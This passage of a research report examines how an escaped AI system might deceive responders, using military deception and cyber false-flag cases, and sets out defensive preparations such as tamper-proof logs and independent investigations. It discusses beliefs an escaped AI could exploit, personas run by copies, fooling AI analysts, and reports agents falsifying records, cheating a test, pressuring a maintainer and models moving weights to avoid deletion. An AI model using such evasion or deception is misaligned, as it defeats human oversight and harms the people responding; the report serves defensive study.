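| Authenticate messages and act on failures | Mixed: the Dutch checks worked, but SOE ignored them | Little direct testing of how staff respond |
| Search for incongruities | Mixed: Marks succeeded, but Angleton saw plots that did not exist | Little direct testing |
| Appoint devil's advocates or separate staff | Weak: Israel was surprised again in 2023 | Sincere dissenters did better than appointed ones |
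| Analyse competing hypotheses | Weak: the Midway reworking relies on hindsight | Several tests, with little or no benefit |

Comparing channels ranks first because it worked on more than one problem and there is a clear mathematical reason for it to work. Provoking a reaction gives a clearer answer when it is possible, but investigators need a separate channel to see the reaction. The Americans would have learned nothing from the Midway ruse if they had not been reading Japanese messages.

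ACH ranks last even though it has been tested the most. The practices ranked above it might also do badly in a fair experiment. The historical cases come from people who succeeded, or who failed so badly that somebody investigated. Nobody knows how often a routine comparison of sources misled an investigator. A useful experiment would give some teams planted evidence and others only genuine evidence, then count the deceptions they caught and the true reports they rejected.

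## Have false trails fooled investigators of computer intrusions?

Hackers have planted evidence to make investigators blame someone else, and in at least two public cases the deception worked for a while. These cases are the closest digital precedent for an AI system that misdirects the people looking for it, because the investigators relied on files and logs that an intruder could have altered.

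### How investigators work out who broke in

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical staff establish how the intruders got in and what they did. Analysts combine those findings with other information and develop competing explanations. Senior officials then judge who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one level to the next, since a log can show how somebody entered a network but seldom shows the motive.

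Some kinds of evidence are much easier to fake than others. Rid and Buchanan describe working hours and language as easy to fake. The other entries in the last column are inferences from what an intruder would have to do to fake that evidence.

| Evidence | Example | What faking it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Language and working hours | Spanish slang in a spying program, or servers that go quiet during lunch in Shanghai | Very little |
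| Code | Stuxnet and Duqu, two malicious programs, shared code that was not widely available | Copying public code is easy, but private code has to be stolen or imitated |
| Infrastructure | Servers that a group used in earlier attacks | Taking over another group's servers |
| Capability | Stuxnet's makers probably needed real centrifuges to test their attack on Iran's | The capability itself, though a skilled group can pretend to be clumsy |
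| Motive | A spying program that searched for the word "NATO" | Attacking targets that would interest somebody else |
| Outside intelligence | Intercepted calls between the people who ordered an attack | Control of sources that the intruder may not know about |

Outside intelligence was decisive in the investigation of Moonlight Maze, a spying campaign against the US Defense Department, NASA and other organisations that came to light in 1998. Defense Department staff started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether communications equipment had recently appeared. They attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

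Private companies rarely have such sources. Rid and Buchanan think only states can attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. Edwards (2017) points out that it is hard to disguise an attack completely, but also hard to guarantee where digital evidence came from.

### TV5Monde and the "CyberCaliphate"

On 8 April 2015, intruders took the French television network TV5Monde off the air and posted jihadist messages on its website and social media accounts. They called themselves CyberCaliphate and claimed to support Islamic State. The French government spoke of a "terrorist attack", according to The Independent's *TV5Monde hack*. The claim was plausible because France was taking part in air strikes against Islamic State. SecurityWeek reported that experts had also found evidence linking malicious software to an individual in Iraq.

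The Moscow Times' *France 'Probing' Russian Involvement After TV Channel Hacked* (2015) reported that by 11 June a judicial source was saying investigators leaned towards Russian hackers and no longer treated the Islamist theory as their main lead. The public error lasted about two months, though investigators may have had doubts earlier. France did not formally accuse Russian military intelligence until ten years after the attack, in the French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025).

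The published record does not show clearly which evidence changed the investigators' minds. The French magazine L'Express reported that the hackers had typed their code on a Cyrillic keyboard during Moscow office hours, but another group could have faked both.

*Lessons from TV5Monde 2015 Hack* (msuiche, 2017) summarises the French cybersecurity agency's reconstruction of the intrusion, which the agency presented at a conference in 2017. Investigators collected about 300 gigabytes of compressed logs and 13 terabytes of copied disks and memory. They noticed an administrator account with an English name in a directory that was otherwise in French, and they traced the first entry to 23 January. The intruders had spent weeks collecting passwords from the network's internal wiki and checking that they still worked. That much preparation suggests a patient, organised group but doesn't point to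 Russia in particular.

The intruders had also installed a remote-control program that they never ran. The summary calls it a decoy, but the agency was not sure why it was there.

The false claim of responsibility probably did little to hinder the repairs. The agency wanted to learn when the attack happened, how the intruders carried it out and what they did, and it could learn all of that without knowing who they were. The claim mattered more to the government, which had to decide whom to accuse.

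### The forged fingerprint in Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a malicious program called Olympic Destroyer shut down display monitors and Wi-Fi and took the Games' website offline. According to *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, from the Russian security company Kaspersky's research site Securelist, an Israeli company announced links to Chinese hackers three days after the attack, press reports suggested Russia, and other analysts saw similarities to North Korean code. On 14 February, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) declined to name a culprit and warned that such a mixture of clues might itself be a false flag.

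The most convincing clue pointed to Lazarus, a hacking group that many researchers link to North Korea. Programming tools leave traces in the files they produce, which analysts sometimes use as a fingerprint of the author. The fingerprint in one part of Olympic Destroyer matched Lazarus perfectly and matched no other file known to Kaspersky. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that the company's researchers preliminarily concluded from this and other similarities that Lazarus was responsible.

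Some researchers remained sceptical. North Korea had no obvious reason to sabotage an event whose opening ceremony Kim Jong-un's sister was attending. Lazarus also protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters, while the password in this attack was "123". The researchers therefore compared the fingerprint with the code by hand and found that they did not match. Somebody had forged the fingerprint to look like Lazarus's. Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, 27 days after the attack.

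The researchers also found a copy of the same component with its original fingerprint. The copy's timestamp was almost two hours after the attack had begun at nearby ski resorts. They think the attackers were hurrying to make the damage take effect sooner. The attackers may have forgotten to add the forgery in their haste.

Motive was a good reason to look again, but it could not have been conclusive, because a plausible theory of what an enemy will do can be wrong, as Stalin's was. The comparison with the code was much stronger evidence, because the fingerprint did not match the code it was supposed to describe.

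Kaspersky exposed the forgery within a month, so its researcher Vitaly Kamluk seems too gloomy in telling reporters that "Attribution is not just difficult, it's getting impossible," as quoted in The Japan Times' *Olympics hack highlights emerging false flags threat* (2018). But exposing the forgery did not reveal who had made it. The Washington Post had already reported, citing two anonymous US officials, that Russian military spies were behind the attack. The US Justice Department charged six Russian military intelligence officers in October 2020.

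Kaspersky's researchers speculated that the attackers might have wanted to see how analysts reacted so that they could make a better forgery next time. There is no direct evidence of this, but published investigations do give forgers feedback. Rid and Buchanan accept that attackers learn from publicised mistakes, but argue that publishing details improves attribution because other researchers can check and extend the work.

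### Turla's use of Iranian hackers' servers

Turla, a Russian hacking group, had less need to forge evidence because it took over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers. The French Foreign Ministry's *Statement of attribution to Russia of malicious cyber activities targeting France* (July 2026) linked Turla to Russia's FSB security service.

*Advisory* (2019), which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced with the NSA, describes the operation. Turla had broken into the Iranian group's systems and copied lists of the group's victims, credentials and the code needed to build its tools. Turla then used the group's servers to send its own software to organisations it wanted to spy on. The Iranians were almost certainly unaware that Turla was using their tools.

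*Hacking the hackers* (Stubbs, 2019) reported that the Russian group Turla had used Iranian tools and servers to break into organisations in at least 20 countries over 18 months, mostly in the Middle East. Paul Chichester, a senior British official, said the Russians wanted to "masquerade as an adversary which victims would expect to target them". That would make good use of what victims already believed, though Turla also had a simpler reason to use the Iranians' tools and servers, since the Iranians had already done much of the work of getting into places it wanted to spy on.

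Investigators discovered Turla's role from how it used the Iranian tools, since inspecting the tools themselves would only have confirmed that they were Iranian. In some cases, a tool had been installed from an address associated with Iranian hackers, and servers associated with Turla later connected to the same copy. Investigators also recovered a log showing that Turla had scanned more than 3,500 internet addresses for Iranian back doors. The Iranians would presumably have known where they had put their own back doors, so the scan suggested that whoever ran it had the tools but not a complete list of where they were installed.

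It is unclear whether this deception fooled investigators, or for how long. British officials told Stubbs that they knew of no public incident wrongly blamed on Iran. The NCSC correctly reported in November 2017 that Turla was using two of the tools. It established only later that the tools were very likely Iranian, and published that finding almost two years after the first report. Some victims may have privately blamed Iran in the meantime.

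### How often do false trails succeed?

These three cases are public only because somebody exposed them, so they don't show how often false trails succeed. If a false trail succeeds completely, investigators record the attack as the work of whichever group the intruders framed. Intruders could have laid four false trails in total, or 300.

The same problem affects how long the errors appear to last. The errors about TV5Monde and Olympic Destroyer lasted two months and 27 days, but we know this only because people corrected them. Leaving out mistakes that investigators still believe makes errors look shorter than they are. There is also some bias in the other direction, since a forgery that an analyst dismisses in ten minutes is unlikely to become a famous case.

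Rid and Buchanan found that the most convincing published evidence generally came from intruders who made a mistake or didn't consider the traces their methods would leave. More careful intruders are therefore probably under-represented in the public record. Some of the most important attribution work is also classified. A government that detects a false flag may keep quiet to protect its sources, so agencies may have detected many more false flags than the public knows.

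The cases do show that false trails can mislead competent people for weeks. That could be too long during an escape if the right response depends on who is responsible, as RAND's players thought. In July 2026, attribution came nine days after the Hugging Face break-in began, even though there was no sign that the agents had tried to frame anybody. Rid and Buchanan warn that political events can move faster than an investigation.

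### What happened when testers knew about decoys?

Experiments avoid this selection problem because the researchers know what is fake and can count everyone who is fooled. The Tularosa study tested deception by defenders against attackers. *Exploratory Data Analysis of Defensive Cyber Deception Experimentation* (2023), a dissertation, calls it the largest experiment of its kind with human participants.

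*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a study that recruited 139 professional testers, who attack networks with permission to find their weaknesses. The analysis covered 123 of them. Each tester spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. About half also faced 50 decoys, which responded to scans almost exactly as real machines did but could not be broken into.

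The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and warned two of the groups. Slides by Ferguson-Walter (2021) give the warning's wording: "There may be deception on the network."

| Group | People analysed | Average alerts from attacks on real machines through one well-known flaw | Average successful attacks that participants reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
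| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys still hindered people who had been warned that they might be deceived. On several measures, this group made the least progress of all. They first touched a decoy after about 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those without a warning. The researchers think the warned participants were hunting for the deception, and one participant admitted to wasting a lot of time on this.

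Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and the same person also mistook several real machines for fakes. "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot," the participant wrote, meaning a decoy. Some people who were warned about deception but faced no decoys blamed deception for their failures, and one reported that the network was "filled with deception". However, the researchers found no statistically significant effect from the warning alone.

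The warning may have helped in some ways. People who faced decoys without a warning often repeated attacks that could not work, and they saw nearly three times as many failure messages on their screens as any other group. Twenty-two of them tried to log on to a decoy, compared with 11 people who had been warned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues interpret the lower number as another sign of slow progress, because the warned group kept setting off other decoy alarms throughout the day. But it could also mean some of them had become more careful.

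There are reasons for caution about these results. The researchers compared the groups on many measures and left out the non-significant comparisons for lack of space, so some of the reported differences may be due to chance. Participants had one day, while more than half said their usual jobs lasted a week or longer. The warning was also vague, whereas people in an earlier pilot study who knew specifically to expect decoys slowed down at first instead of rushing to find them.

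Still, the study suggests that telling searchers to be suspicious does little good if they can't tell real evidence from fake. The testers could learn about a machine only by probing it across a network the defenders had designed. Kaspersky's researchers were also suspicious, but they could compare the fingerprint with the code. Responders to an escaped AI system might have an even simpler check if a data centre's owner lets them in to inspect the machines.

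## Which lessons of military deception carry over to an AI system?

Responders searching for an escaped AI system would be harder to deceive than German officers were in one respect, because they could often go and look at the machines. The Germans could not drive around Kent and count General Patton's tanks. Still, the conditions that made Fortitude South work have equivalents for an AI system.

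### Would an escaped system meet the conditions for success?

A deceiver has to know what the target believes. An escaped system would start with a good general idea of this, because it could have read the published plans for responding to a loss of control. But nobody knows how closely real responders would follow those plans, so a system that relied on them could misjudge what responders believe. OpenAI's agents made a similar mistake when they relied on a published paper and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

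Controlling several channels of information would probably be the hardest condition for an AI system to meet. Ryan and Singer reprint a CIA maxim, named Jones's Lemma after R. V. Jones, that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels and easier, within limits, as the deceiver controls more of them. A system that had taken over one company's network might control every log its staff could see, which is close to the position Britain was in when it ran all the German agents in the country. If a cloud provider, a network carrier and a second government joined the search, the system would also have to corrupt records in organisations it might never have entered.

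The military lesson about secrecy only partly carries over to an AI system. Military planners protect a deception by telling as few people as possible. Nobody can bribe a copy of an AI system, but investigators who seize a machine that runs one might find the whole plan on it. The developer would normally still have the original model and could put it in a simulation of the incident to see which deceptions it tried. The Germans could not test British planners this way. The results would need careful interpretation, because the model might recognise the simulation, and the escaped copy might have notes or further training that the original lacks.

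The system could easily get feedback by seeing which sites went offline, but this would be hard to interpret. Responders might disconnect a decoy site because they believed in the decoy, or because they were disconnecting every site they had doubts about. To tell the difference, the system would need a source like Ultra, such as access to the responders' email.

At the start of an incident, the system would have the advantage of speed. It could produce a false report within seconds of learning that a decision was due, whereas human investigators, as Bollinger and colleagues point out, work over hours, days or weeks. But Fortitude South had to last for weeks after the landings, and speed does little to sustain a deception for that long. Every extra day gives somebody a chance to visit a site or compare two sets of records.

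### Which beliefs could it reinforce?

Successful deceivers mostly built on what their targets already believed. The table lists beliefs that an AI system might exploit in the same way, inferred from the historical cases and the incidents of 2026. Nobody has caught an AI system exploiting any of them to mislead a search.

| Belief | Why responders might already hold it | Closest historical case |
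|---|---|---|
| A person or a government is behind the attack | This has been true of almost every cyberattack | Stalin expected Hitler to make demands before attacking |
| An agent did the damage by accident | AI agents do cause accidents | Israeli analysts had seen many harmless Egyptian exercises |
| Today's models are not capable of this | Earlier tests found that they were not | Israeli officers thought the Hamas attack plan was unrealistic |
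| The activity stopped because the defences worked | Staff have just worked hard on the defences | SOE trusted the Dutch network it had built |
| Stories about rogue AI are publicity | Dramatic stories can attract investors | British officials suspected that the Oslo Report was a plant |

The first belief has the most support. Bollinger and colleagues note that the standard methods for profiling attackers assume an adversary with human motives and working hours. One investigator they interviewed compared a rogue AI to an alien invasion. Investigators who discover a new Russian hacking group can draw on decades of literature about what Russia wants, but they have nothing comparable for a rogue agent.

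The players in the RAND exercise run by Smith and colleagues considered a rogue AI, but they had a reason to, because the exercise was about artificial general intelligence. Security staff on an ordinary night shift would have no such reason. Their assumption would usually be right, and the system might need to add little or no evidence to sustain it.

Scepticism about rogue AI is also reasonable. Bollinger and colleagues describe a social network, advertised as for AI agents only, where people apparently operated or directed many of the accounts. An official who remembers that episode may be slow to believe a genuine report of a rogue AI.

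### What could it do better than a human deceiver?

Juan Pujol and his British handlers had to keep track of what 27 invented sub-agents were supposed to have seen. An AI system could assign a copy of itself to each invented person, and each copy could answer questions at any hour. US doctrine calls for central planning to keep every part of a deception consistent, and copies could largely do this through a shared file. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents coordinated through an improvised message board, mainly to cheat on a test.

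The false people could also be convincing. Investigators told Bollinger and colleagues that they now find it suspicious when a person has no online past, but that AI tools, under human direction, can already invent one. Even a convincing persona can fail, because people can ignore it and check the facts. In July, Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who read the code and rejected it.

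The responders' own AI tools may be a greater weakness. Bollinger and colleagues think any workable detection system must use AI for the first pass, because there are too many signals for people to read in time. Ryan and Singer expect deceivers to target both human decision-makers and the algorithms that support them. A false record that fools one copy of an AI analyst will probably fool the other copies too, so agreement among many copies may add little evidence that the record is real.

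An AI analyst might even side with the escaped system during an investigation, acting as a double agent without having been recruited. Bollinger and colleagues cite research by Potter and others in which AI models tried to prevent another model's deletion by moving its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to a different server. Models also deceived their overseers when monitoring seemed to be off.

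### What would hold it back?

Capable AI needs specialised hardware. A cybersecurity director told Bollinger and colleagues that a frontier model requires at least 8 to 16 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), and that some designs require 72 or more. A software engineer described models that run on consumer machines costing under $5,000 as "really not that smart".

Electricity records could reveal that hardware only if there were a lot of it. Eight GPUs fit in a single server, which draws roughly 10 kilowatts. In a data centre that uses 50 megawatts, that is one part in 5,000, far too little to stand out in the power company's readings for the whole site. Ten thousand GPUs would use about a quarter of the site's power, so meter readings could expose a deployment of that size. They could also expose a decoy made to look like a large deployment if it didn't draw that much power.

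Even a small deployment may be dangerous. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, it is very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored computer cluster. In a test described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a small open-weight model copied itself to machines on three continents.

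Responders and their allies own most of the infrastructure, a large advantage that the Germans lacked in 1944. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down an AI system confined to data centres would be relatively straightforward, but much harder if the system had spread to personal computers. Gruetzemacher warns that closing data centres and networks works only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and wants responders to check that it does. If the machines were in a country that refused to cooperate, responders, like the Germans, would have to guess what was across the border.

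Unlike human planners, who can keep their thoughts to themselves, current AI agents write down much of their reasoning. Responders could read it if a company they work with had stored it. If the agent ran on a private machine, they would probably have to find and seize the machine first.

More copies mean more chances for one of them to give the plan away. If each of 1,200 copies independently had a 0.1% chance of telling a human, the chance that at least one would tell would be about 70%. But copies of the same model are hardly independent, and they may all keep quiet for the same reason. A few of OpenAI's agents considered warning somebody, but none did.

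Finally, the system would have little practice against real investigators. The British, by contrast, learned from the failure of Cockade before they planned Fortitude South. AI models do learn to mislead in games. In *Age of LLM* (2026), language models fought one another in a war game with hidden moves. Their instructions covered only the rules. About 28% of the losers' final messages contained threats or boasts, and some models kept a calm tone while building a missile silo, though the researchers hesitate to call the calm tone a strategy.

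*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a stronger player of a game in which a feint towards one flank can hide an attack elsewhere. The player learned by playing against itself, which is possible because the game has fixed rules and can start again after every defeat. A national emergency has no fixed rules and can't be restarted, so an escaped system might get only one attempt. Its opponents would also be inexperienced, because nobody has yet had to respond to a confirmed loss of control.

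### Does AI favour deceivers or detectors?

Geist and Blumenthal (2019), two researchers at RAND, argued in *Military Deception: AI's Killer App?* that AI would help the side that is deceiving more than the side that is searching. Military planners had expected for decades that better sensors and computers would help the searcher. An army knows its own forces thoroughly, so it can train software to imitate them, while its opponent has to learn from incomplete and possibly false data. The army can also add artificial flaws to its genuine signals, leaving the opponent without clean examples to compare with the fakes. Software that combines reports from many sensors also relies on approximations, which a deceiver might exploit. Geist and Blumenthal called automated deception planners "fog of war machines".

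Only part of this argument applies to an escaped AI system. An army can withhold genuine examples from its enemy, but the system could not, because it would be running on other people's computers and cloud companies have extensive records of ordinary activity. If the developer still has the original model, the searchers may also know the system about as well as it knows itself.

Other military writers accept that AI helps searchers but still expect more deception. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre thinks AI will make forces harder to hide, which will make camouflage and decoys more valuable. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* sums up AI's main use in war as "find and fool". AI is better than people at picking out objects in a cluttered scene, but it is easy to trick.

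Ryan and Singer's 2025 study of Ukraine has evidence for both sides. AI helps analyse large amounts of information there, and anyone can buy detailed satellite images. Yet Russia sends dozens of decoy drones almost every night to confuse Ukrainian air defences, and Ukraine encouraged the belief that it was too weak for a large attack before its 2024 offensive into the Russian region of Kursk. Ryan and Singer expect AI to be essential for exposing deception and therefore to become a target of it.

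New America's *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready* lists three operations that achieved surprise in 2025, including a Ukrainian attack on Russian air bases with drones hidden in lorries. Surprise is evidently still possible despite better surveillance. But hiding drones in lorries does not require AI, and a list of successful deceptions leaves out the operations that surveillance exposed.

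*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that China's armed forces are training to deceive an enemy's AI. In one exercise in the Gobi Desert, the Red side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The Blue side's AI-assisted targeting chose the fakes, and Blue revealed where its own guns were by firing at them. Blue had lost more than half of its firing units when the exercise stopped. Responders could make a similar mistake, because disconnecting a decoy site would show the system what they can detect and how quickly they act.

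The explanation of the trick came from the winning commander, and it is unclear whether human analysts would have done better without AI. Chinese officers do seem to take the risk to their own side seriously. The Defense One article also describes a warning in the Chinese military's newspaper that commanders can become dependent on AI. The newspaper recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers learn when to overrule the software.

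A July 2026 article in Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* describes generative AI as a fog-of-war machine that can fake text and audio communications. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* sets out Geist's argument that such deception could even help nuclear deterrence hold, presumably because neither side could be sure of finding all the other's weapons.

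Which lessons carry over probably depends on the kind of evidence responders use. AI has made false documents and voices very easy to produce, but it has done much less to make a building full of working computers easier to fake. It also lets investigators search far more records than before, although Anthropic's first AI search of its transcripts missed one of four intrusions. A deceiver would be more likely to fool investigators who rely only on digital evidence than those who send someone to inspect the machines.

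### Would physical limits hold against a much more capable system?

Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses human intellect, would face the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They also argue that engineers could base safeguards on those limits.

In one example, Alice sends Bob a secret message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob add protections, ending with a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Every possible message of that length is equally consistent with the text AIvan intercepts, so greater intelligence would not help it work out which one Alice sent.

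AIvan could still try to talk Alice into revealing the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and risks detection, and that safeguards can require several people to agree. If three people each had an independent 10% chance of giving in, the chance of all three giving in would be 0.1%. But one forged order might persuade all of them, and in the worst case the chance would stay at 10%.

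They present their view as a hypothesis and do not claim that perfect defence is possible. *Option control*, an essay on preventing AI takeover, examines a much bleaker hypothesis, that only a superintelligent agent could stop another. One reason for pessimism is that the people who must build the safeguards make mistakes. With Stuxnet, human attackers reached equipment that Iran deliberately kept off the internet.

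The hypothesis is compatible with Vermeer's doubts about existing tools for stopping a rogue AI, because engineers would have to build the safeguards before it escaped.

Physical limits constrain what a system can do, but they don't ensure that people draw the right conclusions. Even a more intelligent system could not run a server without electricity or change a meter it had no way to reach, but it might persuade people to ignore the reading. The Germans counted the divisions in Patton's army group even though most of it did not physically exist. Gruetzemacher argues that defenders do not need to outsmart a superintelligence if they rely on constraints it cannot get around. Against deception, this works only if someone takes the relevant measurement and believes it.

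Greater intelligence would not guarantee a successful lie. Geist and Blumenthal observe that wrong assumptions lead even a superintelligent AI to wrong conclusions. A system that misjudged which records responders could see might forge the wrong ones.

Physical evidence would help least in deciding when the emergency was over. A model with 27 billion weights takes up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it fits on an ordinary memory stick. A stored copy needs no GPUs and sends no network traffic. *The Closing Window* warns that even if only a limited group had received a dangerous model, it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied it further.

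## What can responders prepare before an incident?

Responders can decide in advance which evidence to rely on and what to do while they are still unsure, even though nobody can anticipate every false signal an escaped AI system might produce.

| Preparation | False beliefs it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Records that the system cannot alter | The wrong culprit, or a true warning that looks false | Storage, and separate staff to run it |
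| Separate communications | Any belief that a forged message could support | Spare equipment and regular practice |
| Inventories of hardware and power use | The wrong place or extent, or a false alarm | Staff time, and sharing confidential data |
| Analysis tools that responders have already tested | The wrong culprit, or a true warning that looks false | Computers to run them on |
| Outside investigators | The wrong culprit, or a true warning that looks false | Weeks of work and access to company secrets |
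| A standard of proof for the all-clear | A false all-clear | Longer disruption |

### Records and messages out of the system's reach

An investigator who doubts a log needs another copy that the intruder could not have changed. A company can make one by sending each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts new entries but won't change or delete old ones. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) includes securing the monitors that watch AI agents, and collecting and retaining evidence. (CISA is the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and "super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI of all kinds.)

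OpenAI did not save its agents' message board until July 20, 2026, when agents could already have edited it. An automatic hourly copy, stored elsewhere, would have removed most of the doubt about whether they had. In the earlier example with two sites, a single indicator that the system could not alter raised the probability of the right site from 65% to 97%.

A company that can't afford to duplicate all its logs can give another company a hash of each day's log, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the log. If responders later recompute the hash and it doesn't match the other company's copy, they can tell that the log was altered, but not what it originally contained.

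If an agent writes a false entry while it works, protected storage will preserve it, so investigators also need records from machines the agent never used. The storage needs its own administrators and passwords because an agent may gain administrator access to other systems, as OpenAI's agents did on the software server they were using.

Responders also need a way to talk that the system can't read or imitate. Players in one of the RAND exercises raised this with Smith and colleagues because they thought the scenario's rogue agents would have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a similar compromise on a smaller scale in July, when agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. An intruder with that access might be able to read the responders' plans or send false instructions in a colleague's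 name.

CISA's guide to ransomware advises victims to coordinate by phone or other means outside the compromised network, so that intruders don't learn they have been noticed. The 2012 edition of NIST's incident guide suggested preparing to communicate in person and on paper. Both methods would also deprive an escaped AI system of feedback on how its actions affect the response.

Phone calls are less trustworthy now that software can imitate a voice. Responders could exchange code words in person beforehand, but they would also need a rule for what to do when someone gets one wrong. During the Second World War, Britain's Special Operations Executive used security checks in radio messages from its agents in the Netherlands but had no such rule. When messages failed the checks, it kept sending agents, and the Germans captured them.

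### Knowing what is in the building

Players in the RAND exercises wanted to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure but didn't know what to disconnect first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is far too broad to identify specific buildings. They also wanted to know which robots and computer-controlled machines the United States had. Somani and colleagues recommended in July 2025 that governments improve the sharing of information about AI risks, including by tracking computing resources.

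A useful inventory requires somebody to walk through a data centre, count the servers and compare the count with the owner's list. Responders would also need months of normal electricity readings to know how much they vary. Many modern meters report over a network, so it would be sensible to have one that a person reads on site.

Even so, the readings would miss a small deployment. Companies may also be reluctant to share the data because it reveals their capacity and their customers. An escaped system could use a central list of computing hardware to find somewhere to run, so whoever keeps the list should store it offline.

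### Who should read the evidence?

Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready before an incident. When it tried to analyse its own intrusion with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. It finished the work in hours, when it would usually have taken days.

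Sherman (2026) points out in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that an American model had attacked an American company and a Chinese model helped with the defence. Using the Chinese model was acceptable for a company in a hurry, but officials trying to establish whether China was behind an attack would be much less comfortable doing so. They would also have reason to avoid a model from the same family as the suspect, though the outside investigators of OpenAI's agents had to use one.

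Responders would be safer preparing two models from different developers to analyze logs, and having a person investigate wherever the models disagree. Agreement between the models would be weaker evidence than it looks, because developers train their models on much of the same text. Responders could test the models by adding false entries to the logs of an old incident and counting how many each model misses. An intruder can leave text in a log that a language model treats as an instruction, so the analysis software should not be able to change or delete anything.

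Outside investigators can check conclusions that a developer would prefer to believe. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some of these agents tried to hide what they had done.

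METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The investigators would ask whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether copies colluded, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. The July investigation supports giving investigators this much access, because those involved did not learn until their third visit that agents had successfully falsified records.

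A full investigation could take weeks or months, too long to guide containment. METR suggests narrower initial inquiries to establish basic facts. Companies could also agree in advance on the terms of an investigation, including who chooses the transcripts and who may publish the findings. Without an agreement, investigators might depend on the company's goodwill. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the July breach.

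### What is worth doing whoever is to blame?

Players in the RAND exercises identified several "no-regret" actions they would take regardless of who had carried out the attack. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications systems, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and draw up plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and autonomous vehicles.

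No-regret actions reduce what a system can gain by framing someone else. Suppose an escaped system does $10 billion of damage a day, and planted evidence against China delays the right response by five days. The delay costs $50 billion. If no-regret actions have already cut the daily damage by 60%, the same delay costs $20 billion.

That calculation leaves out the worst possibility, that officials attack China by mistake and start a war. Hardening critical systems may make this less likely, because officials who had limited the damage might be more willing to wait for better evidence.

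Players in all four exercises also wanted to set up a back channel to China on rogue AI before any crisis. China would presumably deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, so a denial alone would be weak evidence. The channel would be more useful if China could hand over records that American investigators could check.

Calling an action "no-regret" means only that it is worth taking whoever is to blame. A false trail about the AI system's location could still lead responders to isolate the wrong data centre, which would disrupt the hospitals or banks that rely on it. Responders can limit the harm by finding out in advance which services each data centre supports and arranging backups.

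Disabling machines is the hardest of these actions to prepare, because many manufacturers, some of them abroad, would have to cooperate. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines, in case an attacker had compromised the software. If officials can operate a switch remotely, an intruder might be able to as well, and a false alarm might lead officials to use it. Players in two of the exercises raised concerns about security and civil rights.

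### How sure should responders be before the all-clear?

A period without suspicious activity is weak evidence that no copies of the AI system remain, because a dormant copy wouldn't show any activity either. A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence, but only if responders know how often the search would find a copy that was there.

Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that a copy of the AI system survives, and a search would find a surviving copy 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a copy survives falls to about 17%. A second, independent search that finds nothing lowers it to about 4%. But if the first search could miss a copy only when the machine holding it was not in the inventory, repeating the search with the same inventory would leave the chance at 17%.

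Responders can use these figures to decide when to stop. Suppose each search takes a week, containment costs $2 billion a week, and a relapse would cost $30 billion.

| Search | Chance that it finds a surviving copy | Average loss it prevents | Worth another week of containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 13% | $4 billion | Yes |
| Third | 3% | $0.9 billion | No |

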